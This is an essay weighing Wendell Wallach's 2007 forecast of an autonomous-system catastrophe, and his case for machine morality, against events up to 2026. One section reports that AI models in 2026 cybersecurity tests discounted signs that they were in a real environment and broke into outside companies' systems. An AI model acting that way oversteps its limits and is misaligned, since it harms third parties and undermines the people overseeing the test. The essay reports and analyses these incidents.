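# Wendell Wallach's 2007 forecast that autonomous systems would need machine morality

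## What Wallach said at the 2007 Singularity Summit

Machine morality, or machine ethics, is the study of how to build machines that consider morality when choosing what to do. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, helped start the field in the mid-2000s. On 8 September 2007, he told the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that within a few years a computer system acting on its own would cause a catastrophe. He said the catastrophe would start a debate about machine morality, and that machines would need some ability to weigh right and wrong.

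Before Yale, Wallach founded and ran two computer consulting companies, whose clients included PepsiCo International and the State of Connecticut. According to *Wendell Wallach on the Singulairty*, a notice of the talk from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he also designed the first course anywhere on machine ethics and had taught it twice by 2007.

### The summit

The conference was the second annual Singularity Summit, organised by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute, a Californian nonprofit that worked on making advanced AI safe, is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its director, Emerson (2007), wrote in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* that it had kept tickets to $50 to draw a large crowd. Omohundro (2007), one of the speakers, put attendance at about 1,000 people, with more than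 40 media outlets, in *The Singularity Summit 2007*. Bailey (2007) put it at about 600 in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for the magazine Reason.

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable. According to Bailey, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the institute, told the summit that people used the word for three ideas. One is that nobody can foresee what minds greater than ours would do. Another, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil made popular, is that exponential growth in information technology will produce such minds before 2050. The third is that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would do so repeatedly, faster each time. The philosopher Colin Allen, who was then writing a book with Wallach, later declared himself a sceptic about the singularity.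 In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) wrote that its believers assume a great deal, starting with the idea that intelligence is fundamentally computation.

Wallach was worried about autonomous systems, meaning computer systems or robots that select actions without a person approving each one. Many were already in use in 2007, trading shares and managing electricity grids, and none was close to human intelligence, so his warning did not depend on a singularity. By contrast, Kurzweil told the summit to expect human-level AI before 2030, and the entrepreneur Peter Voss thought it quite likely within five years.

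Wallach's remedy was the artificial moral agent, a machine that weighs moral considerations when choosing its actions. In the book he later published with Allen, a moral agent is something that monitors and regulates its behaviour in light of the harm it may do or the duties it may neglect. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews singled out this definition for praise in its review, *Moral Machines*. A machine can meet the definition without being conscious or fairly open to blame, because Wallach and Allen held that only its behaviour matters for the engineering.

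### The talk

Wallach called his talk "The Road to Singularity", with a subtitle about comedic complexity, technological thresholds and "bioethical broad jumps". The fullest written account comes from David Orban, who posted notes from the audience throughout the day. *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (Orban, 2007) puts the start of Wallach's talk at 12.30 and the next panel at 13.10, so its eight sentences of notes cover up to forty minutes of talk and questions. Although Orban put the notes in quotation marks, they are a hastily typed paraphrase with misspellings.

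Bailey heard some of the same speakers as Orban, so we can compare their accounts to check how well Orban took notes. They report Yudkowsky's closing remark on the three ideas of the singularity in nearly the same words. For Sam Adams of IBM, who wanted to raise an AI the way one raises a child, they agree on the gist but not the wording. Orban is therefore probably reliable on Wallach's points but not on his exact phrasing. The blogger Galili listed a recording of Wallach's talk among those on the institute's website that September, and a video reached YouTube in 2012. There seems to be no published transcript of the talk, though Hughes (2007) mentions in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* that the People's Database Project made one of a different summit talk.

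Wallach began by observing that computational theories of the brain dealt in neurons and synapses, the junctions across which neurons signal to each other. He asked about the rest of the brain, mentioning glial cells, which surround and support the neurons, microtubules, which are protein filaments inside cells, and the variation among neurons themselves. He then used physics as a warning. In 1894 the American physicist Albert Michelson thought it probable that his science had already established most of its "grand underlying principles", but quantum theory and relativity both arrived within the next eleven years. Wallach suggested that brain science could be missing principles just as important.

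This argument is weak, since a physicist's mistake in 1894 is no evidence about glial cells, but it did bear on claims other speakers made at the summit. Bailey described a project to simulate the human cortex with 20 billion neurons and 20 trillion connections, and Kurzweil forecast that within 15 years a $1,000 laptop would have the computing power to simulate a whole brain. Estimates like these depend on knowing which parts of the brain do the computing, and they are too low if glial cells do some of it.

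Wallach next said that anyone who wanted to build a conscious machine would first need a better definition of phenomenal experience, such as what it is like to be in pain. This was another reason to doubt short timetables for humanlike machines. It did not make existing machines any safer, because a trading program can wreck a market without being conscious.

Wallach then forecast, in Orban's version, that the world was "just a few years away from a major catastrophy" caused by an autonomous computer system making a wrong decision. The catastrophe would "precipitate the discussion on machine morality". Orban's next line is that artificial moral agents are necessary, followed by the question of how we can make ethics computable. Making ethics computable means putting it into a form that a program can run. Someone has to specify which facts matter morally and what procedure turns them into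 a choice, and the procedure has to finish in time to act.

A second short account, BioEdge's *IS YOUR TOASTER A MORAL AGENT?*, leaves out the forecast but covers some of what Orban missed. Wallach wanted artificial moral agents to have what BioEdge called supra-rational faculties, or capacities beyond reasoning: emotions, sociability, a body in the world, empathy, consciousness, and an understanding of what others are thinking. He conceded that programming these faculties would be extremely hard. He also asked whether lacking a nervous system that emotion can hijack might be a moral advantage for a machine.

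Orban recorded one audience question from afterwards. Somebody said that bureaucracy is how people get trustworthy behaviour out of untrustworthy agents, and asked whether it would also corrupt moral ones. No answer is on record. The panel that followed discussed whether machines should have rights, and Barney Pell, who ran a search company, said that robots would have rights when they claimed them.

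CNET, the technology news site, ran a report headlined "A call for machine morality". Its one-sentence abstract mentions a political response "on par with 9/11", a detail found in neither Orban nor BioEdge. The abstract does not name the speaker. Wallach is the most likely source, given the headline and the match with Orban's notes. But Yudkowsky and the engineer J. Storrs Hall also spoke about the morals of machines that weekend, and Bailey reported only their remarks on the subject, without mentioning Wallach.

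### What he had argued nine months earlier

Wallach had already made much of this case on 10 December 2006, in a lecture at a law colloquium run by the Terasem Movement in Florida. The published lecture, *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007), does not record his exact words in San Francisco, but it gives the reasoning that Orban's notes lack.

Wallach said that computer systems were making more decisions that could help or harm people, and that in many situations the engineers who designed them could not necessarily predict what they would do. He thought people were therefore "probably" going to need artificial moral agents sooner rather than later, and "may be just on the cusp of the first crisis" caused by a machine doing something nobody had anticipated. By September, at least in Orban's notes, he was no longer qualifying these claims. Either Wallach had grown more confident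 or Orban, typing fast, left out the qualifiers.

The lecture also includes the only concrete example of a crisis that Wallach offered in either place. He said that automated computer trading had worsened the 1997 Asian financial crisis and brought world markets close to a meltdown, with effects that were still contributing to instability in Brazil a year later. The example is awkward, both because economists usually explain that crisis by fixed exchange rates and short-term foreign debt, with trading programs playing a minor role, if any, and because if 1997 counts, the "first crisis" was already nine years in the past. Still, it shows that the harm he had in mind could be financial and that the machine could be one cause among several.

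In this lecture too, he asked how to make ethics computable, and he explained why this was hard. Moral rules conflict, and somebody has to rank them. Any moral theory also faces what AI researchers call the frame problem, the difficulty of limiting what a system must consider before it acts. A machine trying to do right would need to know a lot about human psychology and the effects of its own actions, and it would have to judge whether it had enough information to act. People manage with incomplete information, but computers in 2006 mostly did not.

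Wallach listed some moral advantages a computer might have. It could consider many more options than a person, who tends to settle for the first one that feels acceptable. It might have no greed, provided nobody built greed in, which he called a major presumption. It would also be free of the emotions that carry people away, which is the background to the remark about emotional hijacking. But he also raised the view, which goes back to the philosopher David Hume, that moral judgement grows out of some feelings. Machines given feelings might then lose part of the advantage of being machines. He left the matter unresolved, and by BioEdge's account he was still asking about it in September.

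Wallach was more willing to make predictions about the law. He expected companies to raise the question of legal personhood for machines early, before machines merited it, because personhood would shift liability for unpredictable behaviour away from the companies.

### The book

Wallach and Allen were still writing their book at the time of the summit. Emerson's press release listed Wallach as the author of *Machine Morality: From Aristotle to Asimov and Beyond*, and IEET named MIT Press as the publisher. By 31 January 2008, a Union College (2008) lecture announcement gave the forthcoming book's title as *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right From Wrong*. The publisher also changed, to Oxford University Press. An entry for 24 November 2008 on their blog, Moral Machines (2008), points to a New York Times article that mentioned the book's publication, though many references date the book to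 2009.

The forecast is on the book's fourth page, so this is the best-attested wording. Beavers, in *Moral Machines*, a review for the magazine Philosophy Now, quotes it as saying that within the next few years there would be a "catastrophic incident" caused by "a computer system making a decision independent of human oversight". This is close enough to Orban's version to confirm that he had the substance right, but the decision no longer has to be wrong, only made without human oversight. "The next few years" also now ran from 2008, which made the deadline a year later.

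### Three claims and what they leave open

The forecast and the line after it contain three claims, and events could bear out any one of them without the others.

Wallach's disaster claim is that an autonomous system's decision would cause a catastrophe within a few years of 2007. He gave no date, and "a few years" could end in 2010 or 2014. He also set no threshold for a catastrophe, in deaths or in money. Going by his 1997 example, financial losses count, including losses that a machine only made worse. It is also unclear what counts as a decision. The term seems to cover a program that does exactly what its designers specified in a situation they never pictured, but it may not cover a machine with a broken sensor. Wallach gave no probability, so we can't tell whether he thought the disaster nearly certain or just more likely than not.

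The reaction claim is that this catastrophe would set off a large public and political response, including a debate on machine morality. Orban's word was "precipitate", so a debate that began for some other reason would not support the claim. The debate would also have to reach beyond specialists, who had been discussing the subject since before the summit. How far beyond depends heavily on whether the CNET abstract's comparison to the attacks of 11 September 2001 was Wallach's. Those attacks led to a war in Afghanistan, a new US cabinet department and wide new surveillance powers. Very few events have had a response on that scale. If the comparison was not his, a round of legislative hearings and a year of newspaper columns might be enough.

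The necessity claim is that increasingly autonomous systems make artificial moral agents necessary. It has no deadline, and it could be true even if no disaster ever came. Orban's note does not record what the agents are necessary for. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, published in Philosophy Now in 2009, Wallach wrote that they are needed for safety once machines meet situations their designers could not anticipate. The alternative he allowed was to stop such machines, so moral agents are necessary only if people keep building autonomous systems. He did not say how much moral judgement a machine would need before it was safe to let it act alone.

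## Did the predicted disaster and political reaction follow?

Wallach and Allen predicted a disaster twice in the autumn of 2008. On 13 October, Wallach and Allen (2008) wrote on their blog that it was "just a matter of time" until a computer's or robot's decision caused a human disaster, probably in circumstances the designers could not predict. This version could not be proved false because it gave no date. Their book, published a month later, made a testable prediction that the catastrophe would happen within the next few years.

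The book also gives some idea of the scale of disaster they had in mind. According to Yale Scientific's review, it describes a fictional day in 2012 when cascading blackouts hit the East Coast of the United States and trading programs, power plants and security systems react to one another's decisions. By the end, hundreds of people are dead and billions of dollars are lost. The story is the closest either Wallach or Allen came to giving a threshold, though they meant it as an illustration and did not forecast that year or death toll.

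### A test for the disaster claim

To confirm the claim, an event must have done great harm within a few years of 2007. A main cause must have been a decision that an autonomous system made without a person's approval.

On a strict reading, large harm means hundreds of deaths or lasting losses in the billions, as in the 2012 story. The machine's decision must be the main cause, and the deadline is the end of 2012. On a loose reading, a huge temporary loss also counts, and the machine can be one of several causes, as in Wallach's example of the 1997 financial crisis. The deadline is then 2014.

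A serious problem with the loose reading is that such events were already happening. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book's own example of why the world needs artificial moral agents is the North American blackout of 2003, when control systems shut down power plants and left people almost no time to step in. The blackout hit about 50 million people and cost billions of dollars. Official investigators blamed overgrown trees and a failed alarm system, among other things, so the automatic shutdowns were one of several causes. Military examples go back further. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, traces how flawed software development contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and to Patriot missile batteries shooting down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. If events like these count, Wallach was predicting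 another event of a kind that already happened every few years.

| Case | Harm | Was an unapproved machine decision a main cause? | Within a few years of 2007? | Could moral evaluation by the machine have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African gun, 2007 | 9 dead, at least 14 wounded | No, a part failed | Yes | No |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | About $1 trillion in share value, mostly regained | Yes, among several causes | Yes | Perhaps, but a price limit would have done |
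| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 dead | Yes, on false sensor data | No | No |
| AI cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Break-ins to outside systems | Yes | No | Yes |

### The South African gun

The first possible example of the predicted disaster came five weeks after the summit, on 12 October 2007, when a computerised anti-aircraft gun fired on soldiers in its own line during an army exercise in South Africa. Time reported that such guns could acquire targets and reload on their own, and that a burst lasting an eighth of a second killed nine people and wounded 15. Most other accounts give 14 wounded.

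Some early coverage blamed software. The blog Lemonodor (2007) presented two versions. In one, a software bug made the gun swing through a full circle and fire hundreds of shells. In the other, a mechanical failure sent 15 to 20 rounds to the left. The second version has better support. An army spokesman quoted in MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* assumed a mechanical problem and said the gun had jammed before it opened fire. According to a Mail & Guardian report cited in a later MountainRunner post, technicians had just finished repairing it. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, also blamed a mechanical failure when he presented the military inquiry's findings in January 2008.

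In that case the gun did not decide anything. In his review of the book, Beavers pointed out that a toaster that bursts into flames and burns down a house is defective, not immoral. The same is true of the gun, and an ability to weigh harm would not have prevented a mechanical failure. Wallach and Allen did not treat the accident as the disaster they had predicted either. In their October 2008 post, they mentioned the nine deaths but still placed the disaster in the future.

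### The Flash Crash

In 2009 Wallach wrote in Philosophy Now that computer systems were most likely to harm numbers of people through power grids, financial networks or weapons. A year later a financial network provided his best case. On 6 May 2010 US share indices dropped by 9% and over $1 trillion in value vanished within 30 minutes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?*

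In a joint report that September, the federal regulators of shares and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, found that a large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then rapidly traded them back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster as the market fell. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

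This fits Wallach's description fairly well. Several programs, most of them working as designed, produced a result no designer had imagined, and no person approved the individual trades. But people were heavily involved. A trader had chosen the program's settings, and US authorities later accused another trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, of helping to cause the fall by placing orders he never meant to have filled.

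The harm is also hard to call a catastrophe, since the market recovered most of its losses the same afternoon. The io9 article *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, written after the crash, described it at length as a warning but still predicted that the first real AI catastrophe was several decades away.

A program that could recognise that its selling was hurting other people might have slowed down. A program with a price limit, which someone could have set that morning, would also have slowed down, and the five-second pause worked without any moral judgement.

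A smaller failure occurred on 1 August 2012, the year in which the book set its fictional disaster, when a trading program at the brokerage Knight Capital flooded the market with millions of trades. The SEC later found that the firm had accidentally reactivated old code and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The losses were permanent this time, but they fell mainly on one company and its investors. Wallach and Allen (2012) posted a link to the New York Times report on the failure but did not say that their prediction had come true.

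### The 737 MAX crashes

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX did far more harm. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air falsely indicated that the nose was dangerously high. In response, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it.

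MCAS acted without the pilots' approval, and Boeing had left it out of their manuals before the first crash. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on a single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. A US House committee reported in 2020 that the causes included faulty engineering assumptions, concealment by Boeing and poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration.

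By the definition of an autonomous system used here, the crashes meet every condition except the date, since they came more than a decade after the talk, too late even on the loose reading. They also give little support to Wallach's remedy. Beavers placed the autonomous machines of 2009 somewhere between a digital thermostat and HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and MCAS was very close to the thermostat. If Boeing had added software that put passengers' lives above everything else, the same false reading would have led it to push the nose down too, because that is how to save an aircraft that is about to stall. MCAS needed a second sensor and a limit on how often it could act, and Boeing's redesign added both.

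### The 2026 test incidents

The latest cases are also the closest to Wallach's idea of a machine deciding badly in a situation its designers had not foreseen. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

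People set up the tests and made the configuration mistake, but nobody approved the model's decision to continue against real targets. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which moral evaluation by the machine could plausibly have changed the outcome. A model that took into account the possible consequences if the simulation were real would have stopped to check. Better isolation of the tests would also have prevented the break-ins, but only because the testers would have ruled out the situation in advance. However, the incidents came 19 years after the talk, and break-ins during testing fall well short of a catastrophe.

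### Other candidates

Other events between 2007 and 2026 could also count as the predicted disaster. Macrae, drawing on reports by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes four fatal crashes of cars under computer control or guidance between 2016 and 2019. In one, an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In each crash, a machine acted in traffic without a person approving its moves, but only one person died.

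Australia's Robodebt scheme was much larger. From 2015 to 2019 the government removed most human checks and used an automated calculation to decide that hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients owed it money. The debts were unlawful and totalled well over A$1 billion, and a royal commission heard evidence linking the scheme to suicides. It is arguably the clearest large-scale harm from unsupervised computer decisions in the period. Like the 737 MAX crashes, it came after Wallach's deadline. The fault also lay in a rule that officials had chosen and defended, so a morally sensitive program would have had to refuse government policy to prevent the harm.

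The Independent reported a record 253 AI incidents in 2024, but also quoted Mario Herger, a technology researcher, on the fear that nobody would take the threat seriously until an "AI Pearl Harbour". Wallach had expected roughly such an event by about 2012, but nothing up to early December 2026 clearly qualifies.

So the disaster claim fails on the strict reading. The Flash Crash satisfies the loose reading, but the 2003 blackout would have too if it had happened a few years later, and a forecast that easy to satisfy deserves little credit. Wallach does not seem to have claimed success. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *A Dangerous Master* (2015), he made a new prediction that crises and tragedies made possible by new technologies, from synthetic biology to AI, would increase dramatically over the next 20 years. He said he hoped the warning would lead people to prove him wrong.

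### Did a disaster start the debate?

Right after the forecast in their book, Wallach and Allen compare the predicted disaster to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They expected a similarly broad range of political responses, from more spending on the technology to calls for a ban, even if the disaster killed fewer people. This passage makes it more likely that the comparison in CNET's abstract was Wallach's. It also gives a standard for judging the predicted reaction, and one that is slightly easier to meet, since a response can be broad without leading to a war.

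None of the four cases came close to even that. The gun accident led to a military inquiry. After the Flash Crash, US regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading in a single share when its price moves too fast. The Knight Capital episode helped bring about a Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2012. Witnesses there discussed "kill switches" that would let an exchange cut off a firm that exceeded its trading limits, according to *Senate Banking Subcommittee Discusses Computerized Trading With Industry Experts*, a summary by the trade association SIFMA. These were sensible repairs to financial markets, but hardly anyone involved asked whether trading programs should have morals.

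The 737 MAX crashes drew the largest response. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, which stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Congress investigated, and a December 2020 law tightened the certification of new aircraft. The debate was about Boeing's honesty and about regulators who let the company check much of its own work. The crashes were a fair test of Wallach's idea that such a disaster would turn the public towards machine morality, because they killed 346 people and a computer program was central to the story. They did not have that effect, and people reasonably blamed the company.

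The debate on machine morality spread beyond specialists without a catastrophe to prompt it. Love of All Wisdom's *On the ethics of robots* (2012) noted that The Economist took up the subject in June 2012, asking whether a drone should fire on a house that might shelter civilians and whether a driverless car should swerve to spare pedestrians if doing so would endanger its passengers. The magazine raised these questions because engineers were already building machines that would face such choices.

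Governments took up the issue because of weapons. In late 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomous weapons, and Rough Type's *Moral code* quoted it as meant to reduce failures leading to "unintended engagements". The same year Human Rights Watch called for a total ban. *Main Themes in Chapters 12 and 13* (Howard, 2021), lecture notes on one of Wallach's later books, gives the core of the group's argument, which is that morality requires emotion, computers cannot feel emotion, and so nobody should let them make ethical decisions. This dispute about machine morality used almost the same terms as Wallach had in 2007. It reached diplomats in Geneva, who held meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014. No disaster had forced them to meet, and they were trying to prevent one.

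In *Tomorrow's smart machines* (2016), an interviewer asked Wallach whether there had been enough public discussion, and he replied, "By no means!" He said the few scholars calling for responsible innovation had been "in the wilderness" until breakthroughs in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, reawakened concern about superintelligence. In 2007 he had expected a disaster, rather than progress in AI, to raise concern.

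The same thing happened on a much larger scale after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, millions of people had used a capable AI system. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and a Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive. That November the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. The European Union had already proposed its AI law in 2021. Politicians acted on warnings of future disasters because the technology was visibly improving and their voters were using it.

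By December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Transformer described them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

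The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The break-ins of 2026 fit that description and may well have strengthened the case for the bills. This is the best evidence for a weaker version of Wallach's claim, that failures by autonomous systems add to existing political pressure. But Wallach said that a catastrophe would start the debate, and legislators had been arguing about AI for years before the break-ins.

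## Does greater autonomy require artificial moral agents?

No single event could settle whether artificial moral agents are necessary, so the claim depends on Wallach's reasoning. He never set it out step by step, but his writings from 2006 to 2009 support this version:

1. Computer systems will act with growing autonomy in matters that affect people.
2. Their designers will not foresee every situation the systems meet.
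3. A system can act acceptably in an unforeseen situation only if it is sensitive to moral considerations.
4. Society will not stop deploying such systems.
5. So people must give these systems some capacity to make moral decisions.

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) argues that designers cannot fully foresee how a machine will behave, partly because hundreds of engineers at different companies contribute to it. Possibly no person or group fully understands how the parts will respond together to something new. The article concedes that a machine may not be to blame for harm it causes unknowingly. But that does not protect anyone from the harm, so a machine has to recognise possible harm and choose its actions accordingly.

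The argument is incomplete because a supervising person could supply any moral sensitivity that acceptable behaviour requires. It also depends on engineers being able to build moral sensitivity into machines. Allen and colleagues called artificial moral agents "necessary and inevitable", but said that if engineers ran into clear limits, people should rely less on autonomous systems and intervene more in their decisions.

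### How much morality a machine might have

In their book, Wallach and Allen place machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. Moral sensitivity is how much things like a person's pain or wishes affect what the machine does. A machine can be high on one scale and low on the other. An autopilot flies for hours with almost no moral sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on ethical problems has some sensitivity but no power to act.

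Machines low on both scales can have operational morality, which is good behaviour that designers build in because they can foresee the situations the machine will meet. Functional morality is higher up, and is a machine's own capacity to assess moral considerations in situations its designers did not foresee. The necessity claim is about this capacity. Full moral agency is at the top, and normal adults have it, which makes them responsible for what they do.

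An elderly woman might refuse the tablets her home-care robot brings each morning. A robot with operational morality would follow a rule its designers wrote for refusals, such as asking again after an hour and then phoning a nurse. It would treat a vitamin and a heart drug alike unless the designers had distinguished between them.

With functional morality, the robot would weigh the harm of skipping this particular tablet against her right to decide. It might let her skip the vitamin but phone the nurse at once if she refused the heart drug. It would also have to handle reasons for refusing that nobody had planned for. Suppose she says the tablets are a different colour from yesterday's. She may be confused, or the pharmacy may have made a mistake, in which case refusing is her safest choice. A full moral agent would handle all this too, and would also be accountable for the decision if she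 died.

*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, by the philosopher James Moor, classifies machines differently. Ethical impact agents help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended it. Moor's example is the robot jockeys that reduced the exploitation of child jockeys in Qatar's camel races. Implicit ethical agents have safety or honesty built into their design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents can process ethical information about many situations and find a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor recommended aiming for explicit agents, because full ones might never exist and settling for implicit ones was "to be content with too little".

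Operational morality is close to Moor's implicit agents, and functional morality is close to his explicit ones. But Moor was asking whether a machine works with ethical principles, while Wallach and Allen were asking whether it can cope with situations its designers didn't foresee. A care robot with explicit principles about medicine might be useless in a fire, while one that had learned from thousands of cases might do well, even if nobody could identify a principle it was using.

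### Is ordinary safety engineering enough?

The best-known attack on the case for artificial moral agents came from van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), two ethicists at Delft University of Technology. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, they examined the reasons machine ethicists had given and found none of them convincing. They also called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Some of the reasons, such as public trust or a better understanding of human morality, could make moral machines useful without making them necessary. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's objections about harm, complexity and inevitability apply directly to Wallach's argument.

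Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accepted that robots were spreading into hospitals, care homes and armies. They cited a 25% rise in sales of professional service robots in 2015, to 41,060. But they said that a machine does not take on a moral role just by working where lives are at stake. A therapy dog in a care home, for example, needs good training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics.

They made the same point about preventing harm. Lawnmowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and when such features are not enough, people restrict where they use the machine. To stop robots from hurting people, they argued, engineers should build safe robots and call them "safe". The word "moral" encourages users to believe that a robot cares about them. Wallach partly agreed about the aim. In 2009, introducing an issue of Philosophy Now, he wrote that for the foreseeable future machine morality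 would mainly be about making autonomous systems safe and making their actions reflect human values.

Those values can conflict with safety. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) is a joint reply by eight researchers who disagreed about a great deal but agreed that the research was worthwhile. One of them, Fabio Fossa, imagined a patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating and let herself die, but whose robot keeps feeding her without hurting her. The robot is safe, but many people would say it is doing wrong.

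In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan identified three kinds of case in which safety is not enough. A machine may allow harm by doing nothing, like a robot that would never push you into a river but would not pull you out either. It may have to choose between people, as a robot triage nurse would if medicine ran short. Or safety may conflict with another value, as when a patient refuses treatment.

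These replies show that a safe machine can still behave badly, but not that it needs functional morality. A designer who has read Fossa can write a rule telling the robot to stop feeding a competent patient who refuses and to call a doctor. Designers can do the same for every dilemma that philosophers have described in print, because they can now foresee it. Alejandro Rosas, another of the eight authors, said much the same about the care robots of the time. In a limited domain, he said, programmers can turn ethical principles into rules that link facts to actions, so the robot needs no moral reasoning of its own. He thought it would need such reasoning once it could learn about any subject and move about freely.

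Adam Poulsen, the lead author, wanted both kinds of morality, with safety taking priority. He described an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls, out of respect for her independence, but locks her out if she is about to hit someone.

### Keeping machines in narrow settings

Designers have less to foresee if a machine does only one thing in one place. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins gave the example of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. Its designers could not predict its moves, but this endangered nobody, because all it could do was play Go. Wallach had made a similar concession in his 2006 lecture, saying that in the short run machines would work in fairly constrained settings and might not need fully developed moral faculties, though they would still have to manage the ethical decisions that arose there.

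Formosa and Ryan explain that Robbins later took the idea further. A dishwasher is safer than a humanoid robot washing dishes because it does the work inside a box, where it cannot hit anyone. The equivalent for self-driving cars would be zones with special road markings and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave people exposed to more dangerous human drivers everywhere else. Even inside a zone, a car could break down in front of another or an animal could get in.

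The roboticist Alan Winfield, also one of the eight authors, rejected the argument from complexity for a different reason. He argued that all robots behave more or less unpredictably because the real world is unpredictable, and that this doesn't specially justify moral agents. This is a fair objection, since a robot vacuum cleaner runs into unforeseen situations every day and plainly needs no ethics, but such situations matter when the machine can do serious harm in them.

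Narrow deployment also fails when the boundary around the system fails, as it did in the 2026 cybersecurity tests. A second barrier might have held, but a model that can break into computer systems is dangerous whenever its barriers fail, and then only its own judgement can restrain it.

### Asking a person first

Keeping a person in charge of each decision would address the problem Wallach raised without building morality into the system. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins gave the example of Corti, an AI system that analyzes emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. It reports its findings to the operator, who decides what to do and so remains responsible.

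Fossa replied that Corti is not autonomous, so it cannot show that autonomous machines can do without morals. If an emergency service automated the whole job, including the decision to send an ambulance, the machine would take over whatever moral judgement the operator had exercised. Some jobs also leave no time to consult a person. Formosa and Ryan pointed to emergency braking, where a self-driving car must act before any passenger could respond. Ben Byford, another co-author of the joint paper, said the same of stock-trading programs and drones, and cited research suggesting that passengers in automated cars would not stay alert enough to take over.

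Often, though, a machine can stop and wait. Fossa considered programming machines to freeze whenever a situation calls for moral evaluation, and objected that they would no longer be autonomous and would lose their appeal. That objection is mainly commercial. A more basic difficulty is that the machine has to recognise which situations call for moral evaluation. If the care robot phones the nurse about every skipped vitamin, she will start to ignore it, so it needs some sense of what is important enough to call about. This is probably the best argument for the premise that unforeseen situations require moral sensitivity, since even the most natural alternative to machine morality requires a little moral sensitivity.

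A machine needs much more than that when its designers did not foresee the situation, it cannot stop safely, and it has no time to ask a person what to do. A self-driving car at speed can be in this position, and so can a care robot alone with a patient who has collapsed. Systems that can face all three conditions at once are a much smaller class than all autonomous systems that affect people.

### How much is enough?

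Nobody has said how good a machine's moral judgement must be before it is better than none. In 2011 the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who doubts that morality consists of general principles, challenged Allen on this in a public exchange. Dancy wrote that people want machines that respond to subtly different situations as a wise person would. He said that nobody had any idea how to build a machine that followed moral principles, and that nobody should be trying. Allen agreed that the rules in ethical theories were less general than philosophers claimed and worked more like rules of thumb. But he rejected an "all-or-nothing view" of what people could expect from the technology. He said that even if full moral agency was the wrong goal, he would need a much more detailed case about the risks to be convinced that nobody should attempt something more limited.

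This is a good defence of the research, but a limited moral capacity also carries a risk. Allen and colleagues had promised industry that moral decision-making would allow machines to be used in settings that would otherwise seem too risky. A care home may see that a robot handles ordinary refusals well and leave it alone with patients whose refusals it cannot handle, which could increase the harm that its moral capacity was meant to prevent.

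In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) concluded that machines were unlikely to have full moral competence but might manage in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity matters less. If so, they would do best where functional morality is least needed. This pessimism is harder to maintain now that the AI models of 2026 can discuss almost any moral problem. However, noticing a problem in the middle of a task is harder than discussing it well, as the test break-ins showed.

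### Obedience and correction

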